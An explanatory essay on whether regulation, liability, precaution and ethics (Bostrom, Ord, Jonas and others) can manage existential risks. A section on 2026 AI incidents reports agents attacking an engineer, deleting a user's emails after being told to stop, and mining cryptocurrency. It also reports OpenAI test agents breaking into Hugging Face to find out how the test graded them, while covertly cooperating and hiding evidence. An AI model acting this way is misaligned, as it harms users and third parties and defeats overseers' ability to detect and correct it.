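# Can traditional ethics and politics manage technologies that could end humanity?

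## What are the usual ways of managing technology, and what makes a risk existential?

Most useful technologies can also injure people, and modern states have developed laws and practices to keep the injuries within limits the public will accept. Regulators, courts, insurers, professions and parliaments all take part. They developed their methods by dealing with harms that were local or at least survivable, such as a drug with a bad side effect, an airliner with a weak wing or a leaking chemical plant. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some technologies have raised the possibility that an accident or a deliberate act could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Philosophers call this an existential risk. They and others disagree about whether the existing methods can manage it, and the debate is now mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

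### The familiar tools

*Learning from accidents* is the simplest of these methods. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders, work out the cause and recommend a remedy, which aviation authorities can then require for every aircraft of the same type. Making or tightening rules after harm has occurred is called reactive regulation, and much safety law is of this kind.

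*Liability* makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. If a drug company hides a danger, the patients it injures can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives other companies a reason to be careful. *Insurance* spreads the cost. It also encourages care, because insurers charge a careless chemical plant more than a careful one.

*Standards and licences* apply before harm occurs. A standard sets how makers must build or test a product, and a licence is permission to sell or operate it. Before selling a new medicine, a company must show a regulator, usually with trials on patients, that the medicine works and is safe enough. This is prior approval, a rule that an activity may not begin until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety. The European Union's AI Act will apply the same idea to AI uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring and critical infrastructure. Providers will have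 to pass a "conformity assessment" before putting these systems on the market.

Regulators cannot scrutinize everything equally, so many rank what they regulate by danger. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of this "risk-based" approach to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers thought industry was overregulated. The regulator decides whom it is protecting and how much risk it will tolerate, sorts firms or products accordingly, and focuses on the most dangerous. One of Fry's examples, the Australian authority that supervises banks and insurers, openly accepts that failures will occur in the financial system and tries only to make them less likely. That aim is sensible for banks, but like most of the familiar tools, it assumes that society will survive a failure and be able to put things right.

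*Cost-benefit analysis* compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, including the value of lower risks of death. For example, an agency considering a stricter limit on a chemical in drinking water compares the cost of filtering with the value of preventing illnesses and deaths. When there is too little evidence for this calculation, officials may turn to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established the harm. Under such a rule, an authority can ban a suspect chemical from children's toys while toxicologists still disagree about its safety.

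Another tool is *professional self-regulation*. A medical body, for example, writes the rules on prescribing and disciplines doctors who break them, on the theory that doctors are best able to judge other doctors. All these tools rest on *democratic consent*. Elected legislatures decide which dangers to regulate and what powers regulators have, residents can object at a hearing on a new chemical plant, and voters can remove the government that approved it.

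### What makes a risk existential

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope may be personal, local or global. A danger is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to live with the damage, and "terminal" if it kills or irreversibly cripples them. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and ozone depletion is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

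Bostrom (2012) later revised this definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* printed in 2013, to cover "premature" extinction and the destruction of life's potential "for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early end can be a catastrophe worth trying to avert. The word "desirable" introduces a value judgement, and critics dispute whose judgement it should be.

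In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord sees three ways this could happen: humans could die out, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, or civilisation could survive permanently in a terrible form. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* collects passages in which he extends "humanity" to any new moral agents that humans may give rise to. An existential risk is therefore a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

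A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of death or damage on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, collect several proposed thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss; the death of a tenth of the world's population; and the death of a quarter, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. These figures are more or less arbitrary, as Sundaram and Mani acknowledge, but the choice among them affects which events count. The 1918 influenza, which killed up to 100 million people, easily passes the 10 million threshold, but even on that highest estimate it killed only 5.4% of the people then alive, well short of a tenth. Most writers treat existential risks as the most extreme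 global catastrophic risks. Sundaram and Mani do so at first, but their working definition makes global catastrophic risk a separate, milder category.

Whether a disaster counts as existential can depend on how the term is defined. A war that killed half of humanity, some four billion people, would meet every death-toll threshold just listed. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, however, it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book *The Precipice*, Ord pointed to the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps a tenth of the world's without bringing civilisation down. This is some evidence that societies can recover from enormous losses, though fourteenth-century villages did not depend on electricity grids or container ports. If the survivors never rebuilt,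 a war with the same death toll would be existential, and Greaves lists such a nuclear war among the cases a definition ought to cover.

The test is therefore whether humanity recovers, which nobody could know on the day the war ended. Greaves notes the same difficulty with a world dictatorship that looks permanent, because an observer shortly after the takeover cannot be certain that it will last. One family of definitions she examines avoids this problem by using how much value humanity could still expect, given the evidence at the time, instead of how much it finally loses. To explain why recovery matters, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to everyone was far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction prevents all the history that might have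 followed. His judgment depends on how much future generations count.

Bostrom's later paper counts "plateauing", in which technology stops for good at a level slightly above today's, as an existential catastrophe comparable in seriousness to extinction. This would be true even if everyone had lasting peace and enough to eat, because humanity would never reach "technological maturity", a state close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. One cause he imagines is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. It seems to follow that a permanent worldwide ban on a powerful technology could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if governments adopted it to prevent extinction.

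Other definitions cover different outcomes. Comfortable stagnation does not fit easily into any of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe, though his general definition, based on lost potential, might still include it. Sundaram and Mani define existential risk as the potential for extinction or for the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, which excludes stagnation. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, instead criticizes Bostrom's threshold as needlessly high because it excludes mass suffering that humanity would survive. A government's promise to reduce existential risk could therefore mean quite different things.

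### Risk and deep uncertainty

In the strict sense, people face a *risk* when they know the odds. A motor insurer with records of millions of drivers can predict fairly accurately how many of its customers will crash next year, but not which ones. Under *deep uncertainty*, nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, argues that certain AI technologies involve deep uncertainty because neither the likelihood nor the size of the harm can be calculated, so a scheme that sorts products by risk has little basis for classifying them.

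By this standard "existential risk" is something of a misnomer, since Bostrom himself concedes that most of it may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method can attach a precise probability. He answers that a danger can be hard to measure without being negligible. Someone who cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion has good reason to stay out. In his view, people should act on the degree of belief that a reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, even if later evidence shows that there was never any danger. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew at the time.

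The cave is an easy example, however. People know that lions exist and roughly where they live, so they have some basis for a guess. They have much less to go on for an event with no past cases, and two careful people may make very different estimates.

### Where the tools come under strain

Four features of existential risks supposedly make them impossible to manage with ordinary methods. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a version of each, and Ord repeats most of them.

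The harm is irreversible. After extinction, nobody is left to investigate the cause, sue the manufacturer or collect insurance. Ord writes that existential risks "allow no second chances", so foresight has to replace trial and error.

The harm also has no precedent. Ord argued to the Future of Life Institute that all natural risks together must come to less than about one in a thousand per century, because humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes. A new technology has no such record, so insurers have no claims from which to set a premium, and analysts have no frequencies to use in a cost-benefit analysis. Bostrom adds that people may fail to take such a disaster seriously because they have never seen one.

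Existential risk also crosses borders, so a licensing system in one country gives no protection against a developer in another. Safety from extinction is what economists call a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it has paid, so each has a motive to leave the expense to others. International law covers several of the relevant hazards, but Sundaram and Mani cite a survey by Kemp and Rhodes which found that the institutions concerned often lack clear means of enforcement.

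The harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Some live in other countries and have no vote where the decision is made. Others are not yet born and can neither vote nor sue.

None of these features is unique to existential risk. A drug that causes birth defects does irreversible harm to someone who had no say, and chemicals that thin the ozone layer cause harm across borders. Existential risk differs in combining all four features, and in that the loss would be total. How far this defeats the familiar tools has to be argued separately for each one.

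AI is the main current case because many who study existential risk consider it the largest single danger, and because private companies are building it for sale, much as others build aircraft or make drugs. Sundaram and Mani report Ord's estimates of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century and about a one in ten chance from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Critics object that these figures are subjective. In 2002, Bostrom worried that someone would build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and mistakenly give it goals that led it to destroy humanity.

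People who take such dangers seriously still disagree about what to do. Some think the usual tools are enough if governments apply them properly. They say that licensing, liability and inspection have made other dangerous industries tolerable, and that AI lacks enforcement. Others would extend these tools, for instance by requiring a company to get a licence before it develops a system as well as before it sells one. Still others think that methods developed from experience cannot handle a disaster that happens only once, and want new institutions to replace them. Bostrom leans this way when he calls the reactive approach "unworkable", and so does Ord when he asks for institutions that will never allow such a catastrophe, though neither has proposed abandoning existing safeguards such as drug trials and crash investigations.

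Critics also object to existential framing, the practice of presenting a technology to the public or to lawmakers chiefly as a threat to humanity's survival. They say this does political harm by drawing attention away from people the technology already hurts and by tempting governments to set ordinary democratic procedure aside. Someone can make this objection whatever they think of the tools, and even if they believe the danger is real.

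## Can societies learn by trial and error when one error could be final?

When Bostrom called the reactive approach "unworkable" in 2002, he was drawing a conclusion from a short argument about where human caution comes from. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People developed their institutions, moral norms and attitudes to danger by living through disasters and adjusting afterwards.
2. Humanity as a whole survived every one of those disasters.
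3. After an existential catastrophe, nobody is in a position to use the lesson.
4. So societies cannot manage existential risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time.
5. Nor can they simply rely on the institutions and norms that earlier disasters gave them.

Bostrom illustrates the first two steps with a list that includes poisonous foods, car accidents, smallpox, the two world wars, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such things have happened often enough for people to learn from them, and even the worst did not change humanity's long-term fate. He thinks neither evolution nor culture has prepared people for a disaster that would change it. The third step is clearly true of extinction. It is also true of a permanent world dictatorship, though for a different reason, because its subjects might understand what their grandparents had done wrong and still be unable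 to undo it.

The fourth step follows from the third. The fifth is weaker, and Bostrom states it cautiously, saying that we "cannot necessarily rely" on what we have inherited. An institution created in response to one kind of disaster may still be useful against another. Drug regulators learned from poisonings to require evidence of safety before a drug is sold, and a legislature could require the same for a product that might kill everyone.

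The argument also has a gap, because people might learn from smaller disasters how to avoid a final one. To rule out trial and error altogether, Bostrom would need the further premise that a dangerous technology's lesser failures teach too little, or come too late, to prevent the fatal one. He does not defend this premise when he sets out the argument. Whether it is true depends on how the particular technology fails and how the particular society responds, so it could hold for engineered viruses but not for power stations.

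Like Ord, Bostrom would replace trial and error with foresight, and he wants governments to accept the expense and moral drawbacks of acting early. He does not consider national sovereignty a legitimate excuse for failing to act. But he also points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it still happened, which is a reason to doubt that foresight is enough.

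### Why early action is difficult

The British technology scholar David Collingridge had already described the practical problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, some doctors objected at once, but they could not show what breathing small amounts of lead for many years would do to people. By the time researchers had strong evidence that it harmed children's brains, refineries and engines all over the world relied on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

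Collingridge advised decision makers to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer technologies that would let them detect mistakes early and reverse them easily. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Bostrom, by contrast, asks for a kind of foresight that Collingridge thought people seldom have. Collingridge's advice still counts heavily against any technology whose failure would be final, because that failure could not be reversed.

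Even if experts foresaw a catastrophe, politicians might neglect it. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener tried to explain why in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The title alters "tragedy of the commons", in which each fisherman gains by catching more until the fish run out. Societies can learn from experience to act together and overcome tragedies of that sort, he said in a lecture summarized by a Cambridge research centre in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. Rare catastrophes offer no such experience. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall an extinction. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a danger to billions may trouble voters little more than a danger to thousands. Finally, courts and voters cannot punish a leader for a disaster that destroys them, so the leader has less incentive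 to prevent it.

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar hazards, but Wiener suggests that it worries less than they do about these rare ones. He concludes that the best reason to act early is that societies can't learn from experience with such hazards, rather than that the effects are uncertain. Many new products have uncertain effects, and people can safely find out what they are by using them. He also thinks some precautions may be unwise, because a measure against one catastrophe may bring on another, and he asks for careful analysis of such trade-offs.

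### What smaller failures can teach

Engineers can reply to Bostrom that smaller accidents usually come before serious ones. In the autumn of 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The near miss had harmed no one and provided all the information the TWA crew needed, but it did not save them because the people who had that information did not share it. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting scheme, run by NASA, so that one crew's narrow escape could help every airline.

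But sharing research findings is not always safe. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans. The researchers soon published their work, which warned other scientists of the danger but also made the result available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

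The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case for learning from error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give such a guarantee, so a government that applied the rule literally would have to forbid everything new. It would also preserve existing dangers, because a new drug or machine often replaces a worse one. Wildavsky thought people have to discover safety by making many small trials, finding the errors while they are still small, and using the knowledge and wealth they gain to cope with whatever comes next.

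He called this capacity to recover from unexpected harm *resilience*, and contrasted it with *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent harm. Anticipation suits dangers that people understand well and can remedy safely, as with vaccination against a known disease. He thought it wasteful against speculative dangers, because a society that spends heavily on preventing many of them has less left to deal with one it didn't foresee.

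But a society can be resilient only if some of its people survive. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, arguing against nuclear power in 1980, wrote that trial and error is suitable only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognize and correct them promptly. Wildavsky's case is strong against people who demand proof of safety for every new pesticide, but weak where a single trial could kill everyone. He could answer that nobody knows in advance which trial that is, which is a real difficulty but no reason to go ahead once there are serious grounds for suspicion. Wiener's distinction is useful here. Wildavsky was right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to forbid a trial, but his advice fails when nobody could learn from the result.

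*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the leading argument that there will be time to learn by trial and error with AI. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They separate the invention of AI methods from the conversion of those methods into products and from the spread of those products through the economy, which they call diffusion. Laboratories may improve their methods very quickly, but diffusion takes decades, because firms have to reorganize and people want proof that a system is reliable before they use it for anything dangerous. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, and the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production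 lines. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said he still expected AI's effects to take decades.

If this is right, most AI failures should be small and happen early. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to a well-known story of AI catastrophe, in which a system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or attempt theft, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more responsibility. They also cite steamboat, mining, meatpacking and early aviation companies, which all competed by neglecting safety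 until regulation made neglect expensive. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading.

People survived all of these harms, so the examples cannot answer the question that Bostrom raised. The essay also assumes that the danger comes mainly from AI in use, and that a system's faults will show up while the stakes are low. Both assumptions could be wrong, because a developer could lose control of a system before selling it, and a system might behave well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this second possibility and treat it as an engineering problem.

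They have since granted that slow diffusion gives no protection against criminals, who can do harm without reorganizing a company. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they rely on resilience instead. When worms first spread across the internet and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, attackers briefly had a great advantage. Software makers and security researchers regained the advantage by finding and repairing flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

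### When people acted before the disaster

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. Joining DNA from different species to make recombinant DNA soon became much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. They did this before anyone had fallen ill and without knowing how likely illness was. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter barriers and weaker bacteria for the experiments they considered riskier. By June 1976 the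 National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, had turned this approach into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

The moratorium worked partly because it was easy to comply with. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists knew one another, there was hardly any biotechnology industry with products to protect, and the delay lasted only months. Further research then suggested that the original fears had been exaggerated, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop before any harm occurs and then loosen a precaution as they learn more. It does not show that they prevented a disaster, because the experiments might never have caused one.

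The ozone treaties had to restrain a large industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on theory and laboratory work. After that, progress slowed. In March 1985 governments signed a treaty in Vienna that required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase CFCs out.

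The response to the ozone hole showed only partial foresight. Governments acted before scientists had fully established what was causing the hole, but they accepted binding international cuts only after the damage was measurable. It also helped that a handful of companies made most CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, expected to have substitutes. The Montreal treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay to comply. Above all, the damage builds up slowly and heals. In 2022 the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. If CFCs had destroyed the layer within a month of their first use, governments would have had no time to negotiate a treaty.

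A more recent warning concerns "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet built. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. The group, which included scientists who had earlier worked towards mirror cells, thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They said that researchers should not try to build one, and that funders should not support such work, unless strong evidence of safety emerged.

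The appeal not to make mirror bacteria comes closest to what Bostrom asked for, because the people best placed to cause the disaster warned of it before they could cause it. It is also a fairly easy case, since no company depends on mirror bacteria and chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. The appeal cannot stop a laboratory that ignores it, and the real test will come when somebody can build the organism and has a reason to want it.

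### When the disaster came first

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. The harm appeared months after the mother took the drug, and it was 1961 before two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately linked the malformations to the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November.

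Legislators acted quickly once the public knew about thalidomide. In the United States, a bill to tighten drug law was struggling in Congress when newspapers took up the story in July 1962. By October, President Kennedy had signed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and get the regulator's explicit approval before selling it. Britain set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963. Thalidomide had harmed few American children because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused since 1960 to approve it without better evidence of safety. She had the power to refuse under a 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The response to the first disaster therefore reduced the harm from the second, as defenders of trial and error would expect, but it took both disasters to produce the modern system.

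Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because near misses are almost all there is to learn from. Some led to changes. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, and in 1963 agreed with Britain to stop testing weapons in the atmosphere. After bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, the US Air Force stopped routinely keeping armed bombers in the air.

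Other lessons were not learned. On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at an American radar station reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, but the signal came from a test tape. In November 1979 a similar mistake put exercise data into the main American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The Air Force moved its testing to a separate site, but a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed many such episodes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that officers and officials often took a narrow escape as proof that their safeguards worked, and that secrecy and fear of blame kept the details from people who might have learned from them.

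The near misses changed equipment and communications far more than strategy. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000, and the United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. No false alarm has led to war, but an all-out war might have left nobody to study the alarm that caused it. Survivors would therefore see much the same record whether they had managed the risk well or had simply been lucky.

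Berg and his fellow biologists gave up a few months' work. Governments with nuclear weapons believed their security depended on them, so they had strong reasons to treat each narrow escape as a technical fault. AI companies compete for customers and investment, so they have more to lose from stopping than the biologists did.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers had several warnings in the first months of 2026. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) discussed loss of control, in which a human operator can no longer prevent or limit what a system does, and suggested that it would probably come gradually. In March, David Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) listed three incidents from the previous three weeks. All involved agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One agent published an attack on a software engineer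 who had rejected its code, another kept deleting its user's emails after she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. People are supposed to learn from minor harms like these.

In July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have contained them. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September, says that hundreds of agents took part to find out how the test was grading them. NDTV's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* says they were seeking the answers to the test, and that nobody alleged malicious human intent. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16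 July, four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its agents had probably been responsible.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, soon revealed that its own AI had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*. By early September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) had counted three major incidents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, said in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that OpenAI had had warning signs and had done nothing about them.

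The reaction was faster than those to thalidomide and ozone depletion. Within weeks, members of Congress had demanded action, and OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work. The chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop and share security tools, although Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* judged it mostly a lobbying effort for open-source models. Platformer also reported that an earlier precaution had made defense harder, a small example of the trade-offs Wiener had in mind. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, so Hugging Face could not use those models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones.

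That summer, more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers, many from the leading AI companies, also called for restraint. Their open letter, described in The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. It resembles Berg's letter of 1974, but Berg's group promised to stop their own experiments first.

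People drew different lessons from the breach. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and expected worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Security professionals mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Techdirt objected that the word "rogue" treats software as human and obscures important issues. As with the nuclear false alarms, the diagnosis affects the remedy, because a company that sees only a weak barrier will strengthen it and carry on.

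Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security professionals that OpenAI failed to use known precautions that would have prevented the breach, but they do not think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking, and that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think they were right to expect gradual change. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted fiercely even though the harm was small.

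That is a fair description of July, but later warnings may not be as easy to see. The agents had been communicating and collaborating without any human noticing, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*, and NDTV mentions attempts to conceal or manipulate the evidence. If more capable agents are better at hiding what they do, developers will learn of failures later or not at all, and Goodin's condition that people can promptly recognize and correct an error will no longer hold. Correction may also be difficult. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Harvard AI scientist Joshua Joseph explained that to shut down a runaway agent, someone would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it was running on and be able to force that hardware off.

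Some planners now distinguish recoverable failures from final ones. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "bounded" for events that are very hard but possible to contain, and "strict" for permanent ones that end in human extinction. The July breach was far milder than either. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If they do, companies and governments will get plenty of practice with the recoverable kind. This practice will help prevent the final kind only if some of the same precautions work against both and companies adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan call it an open question whether the outcry over the breach will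 change how companies behave.

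## Do ordinary moral principles cover the end of humanity?

If people cannot learn from a final mistake, they need moral principles to decide beforehand which risks they may take. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought inherited principles were unfit for this. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984) helped to inspire Germany's environmental movement. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) reports that scholars generally accept that the book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle.

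### Jonas's new imperative

Jonas (1972) had already given the core of his argument in a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*. He starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness, describing how people plough the earth year after year without wearing it out. On Jonas's reading, the Greeks thought nature too large for anyone to damage, so farming and sailing required skill but raised no moral questions, and morality governed only what people did to one another. Its rules, such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself", concerned people who were alive at the same time and usually close by. The effects of an act came soon, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for what happened much later. No disaster was permanent, since new cities rose after others fell. Acting well took little expert knowledge, and Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough.

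Jonas argues that modern technology changed this, because its effects can reach the whole planet and people not yet born, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation faces a situation that earlier experience does not fit. Bostrom reached much the same conclusion about learning from experience thirty years later. Jonas adds that people can now do more than they can predict, so they have a duty to find out as much as they can about the consequences and to hold back where they cannot know them. The old rules about justice and honesty still apply in daily life.

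Jonas adds to these rules an imperative that he words in four ways, one of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He thinks Kant's ethics cannot supply it. Kant told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow without contradicting themselves. But the thought that humanity might end contains no contradiction, so a generation that used up the planet for its own pleasure could pass the test. Kant also addressed individuals, while Jonas mainly addresses governments, because only collective action is powerful enough to threaten the species.

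In 1972 Jonas admitted that he was stuck on the question of why humanity must continue. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas's later answer begins with biology. Every organism strives to stay alive, he argues, so value exists in nature whether or not anyone believes in it. In his view, only humans can take responsibility for other living things, and they ought to keep that capacity in the world. His model of responsibility is the care of a newborn baby, whose helplessness by itself gives the people around it a duty to look after it.

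This is the weakest part of the theory. A hare's wish to escape the fox does not show that there ought to be hares. The baby is a poor model too, because it exists and will suffer if nobody feeds it, whereas people whom extinction would prevent from being born will never need anything. In a note that Dinneen quotes, Jonas concedes that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference". Many people share the preference, but he wanted a proof that would bind those who don't.

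The book's practical rule, which does not depend on the biology, is that decision makers should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" when forecasts conflict and the stakes are very high. They may never gamble with the existence or the "essence" of humanity. Like Ord, Jonas therefore has more than extinction in mind, and he found Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* useful for imagining the loss of that essence. He called this method the "heuristics of fear". People recognize what they would hate to lose sooner than they can say what they want, so picturing a catastrophe helps them discover what they value. Jonas thought it unjust to mock people who warned of a disaster that never came, since their warning may have prevented it. That is fair, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a warning worked or was a false alarm.

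Suppose a company is about to launch an AI system that it believes has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a tenth of Ord's estimate for AI this century. Jonas would forbid the launch, whatever the benefits. His rule helps less when refusing also risks extinction, as it would if the system might stop an engineered plague that could end humanity. Maximin, the related rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has the same problem.

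Jonas also doubted that democracies would obey his imperative. Elected officials answer to people who can vote and complain now. He wrote in 1972 that "the non-existent has no lobby," and that by the time future people can object, the culprits will be dead. In the book he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might be better than a democracy at imposing the necessary austerity, and whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good. The critic Kerry Whiteside reads this as a case for environmental dictatorship. Dinneen replies that Jonas was applying his own method, frightening readers with tyranny so that they would restrain themselves before anyone forced them to.

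Chernilo is less forgiving and thinks Jonas was too impressed by central planning in the socialist countries. The Aral Sea largely dried up after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to grow cotton, which supports his view. Chernilo also asks how much people living now may have to give up, especially those too poor to live decently. And if the point of preserving humanity is to let future people govern themselves, it is odd to take self-government away from those alive today.

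### Anders and Schell on imagining the end

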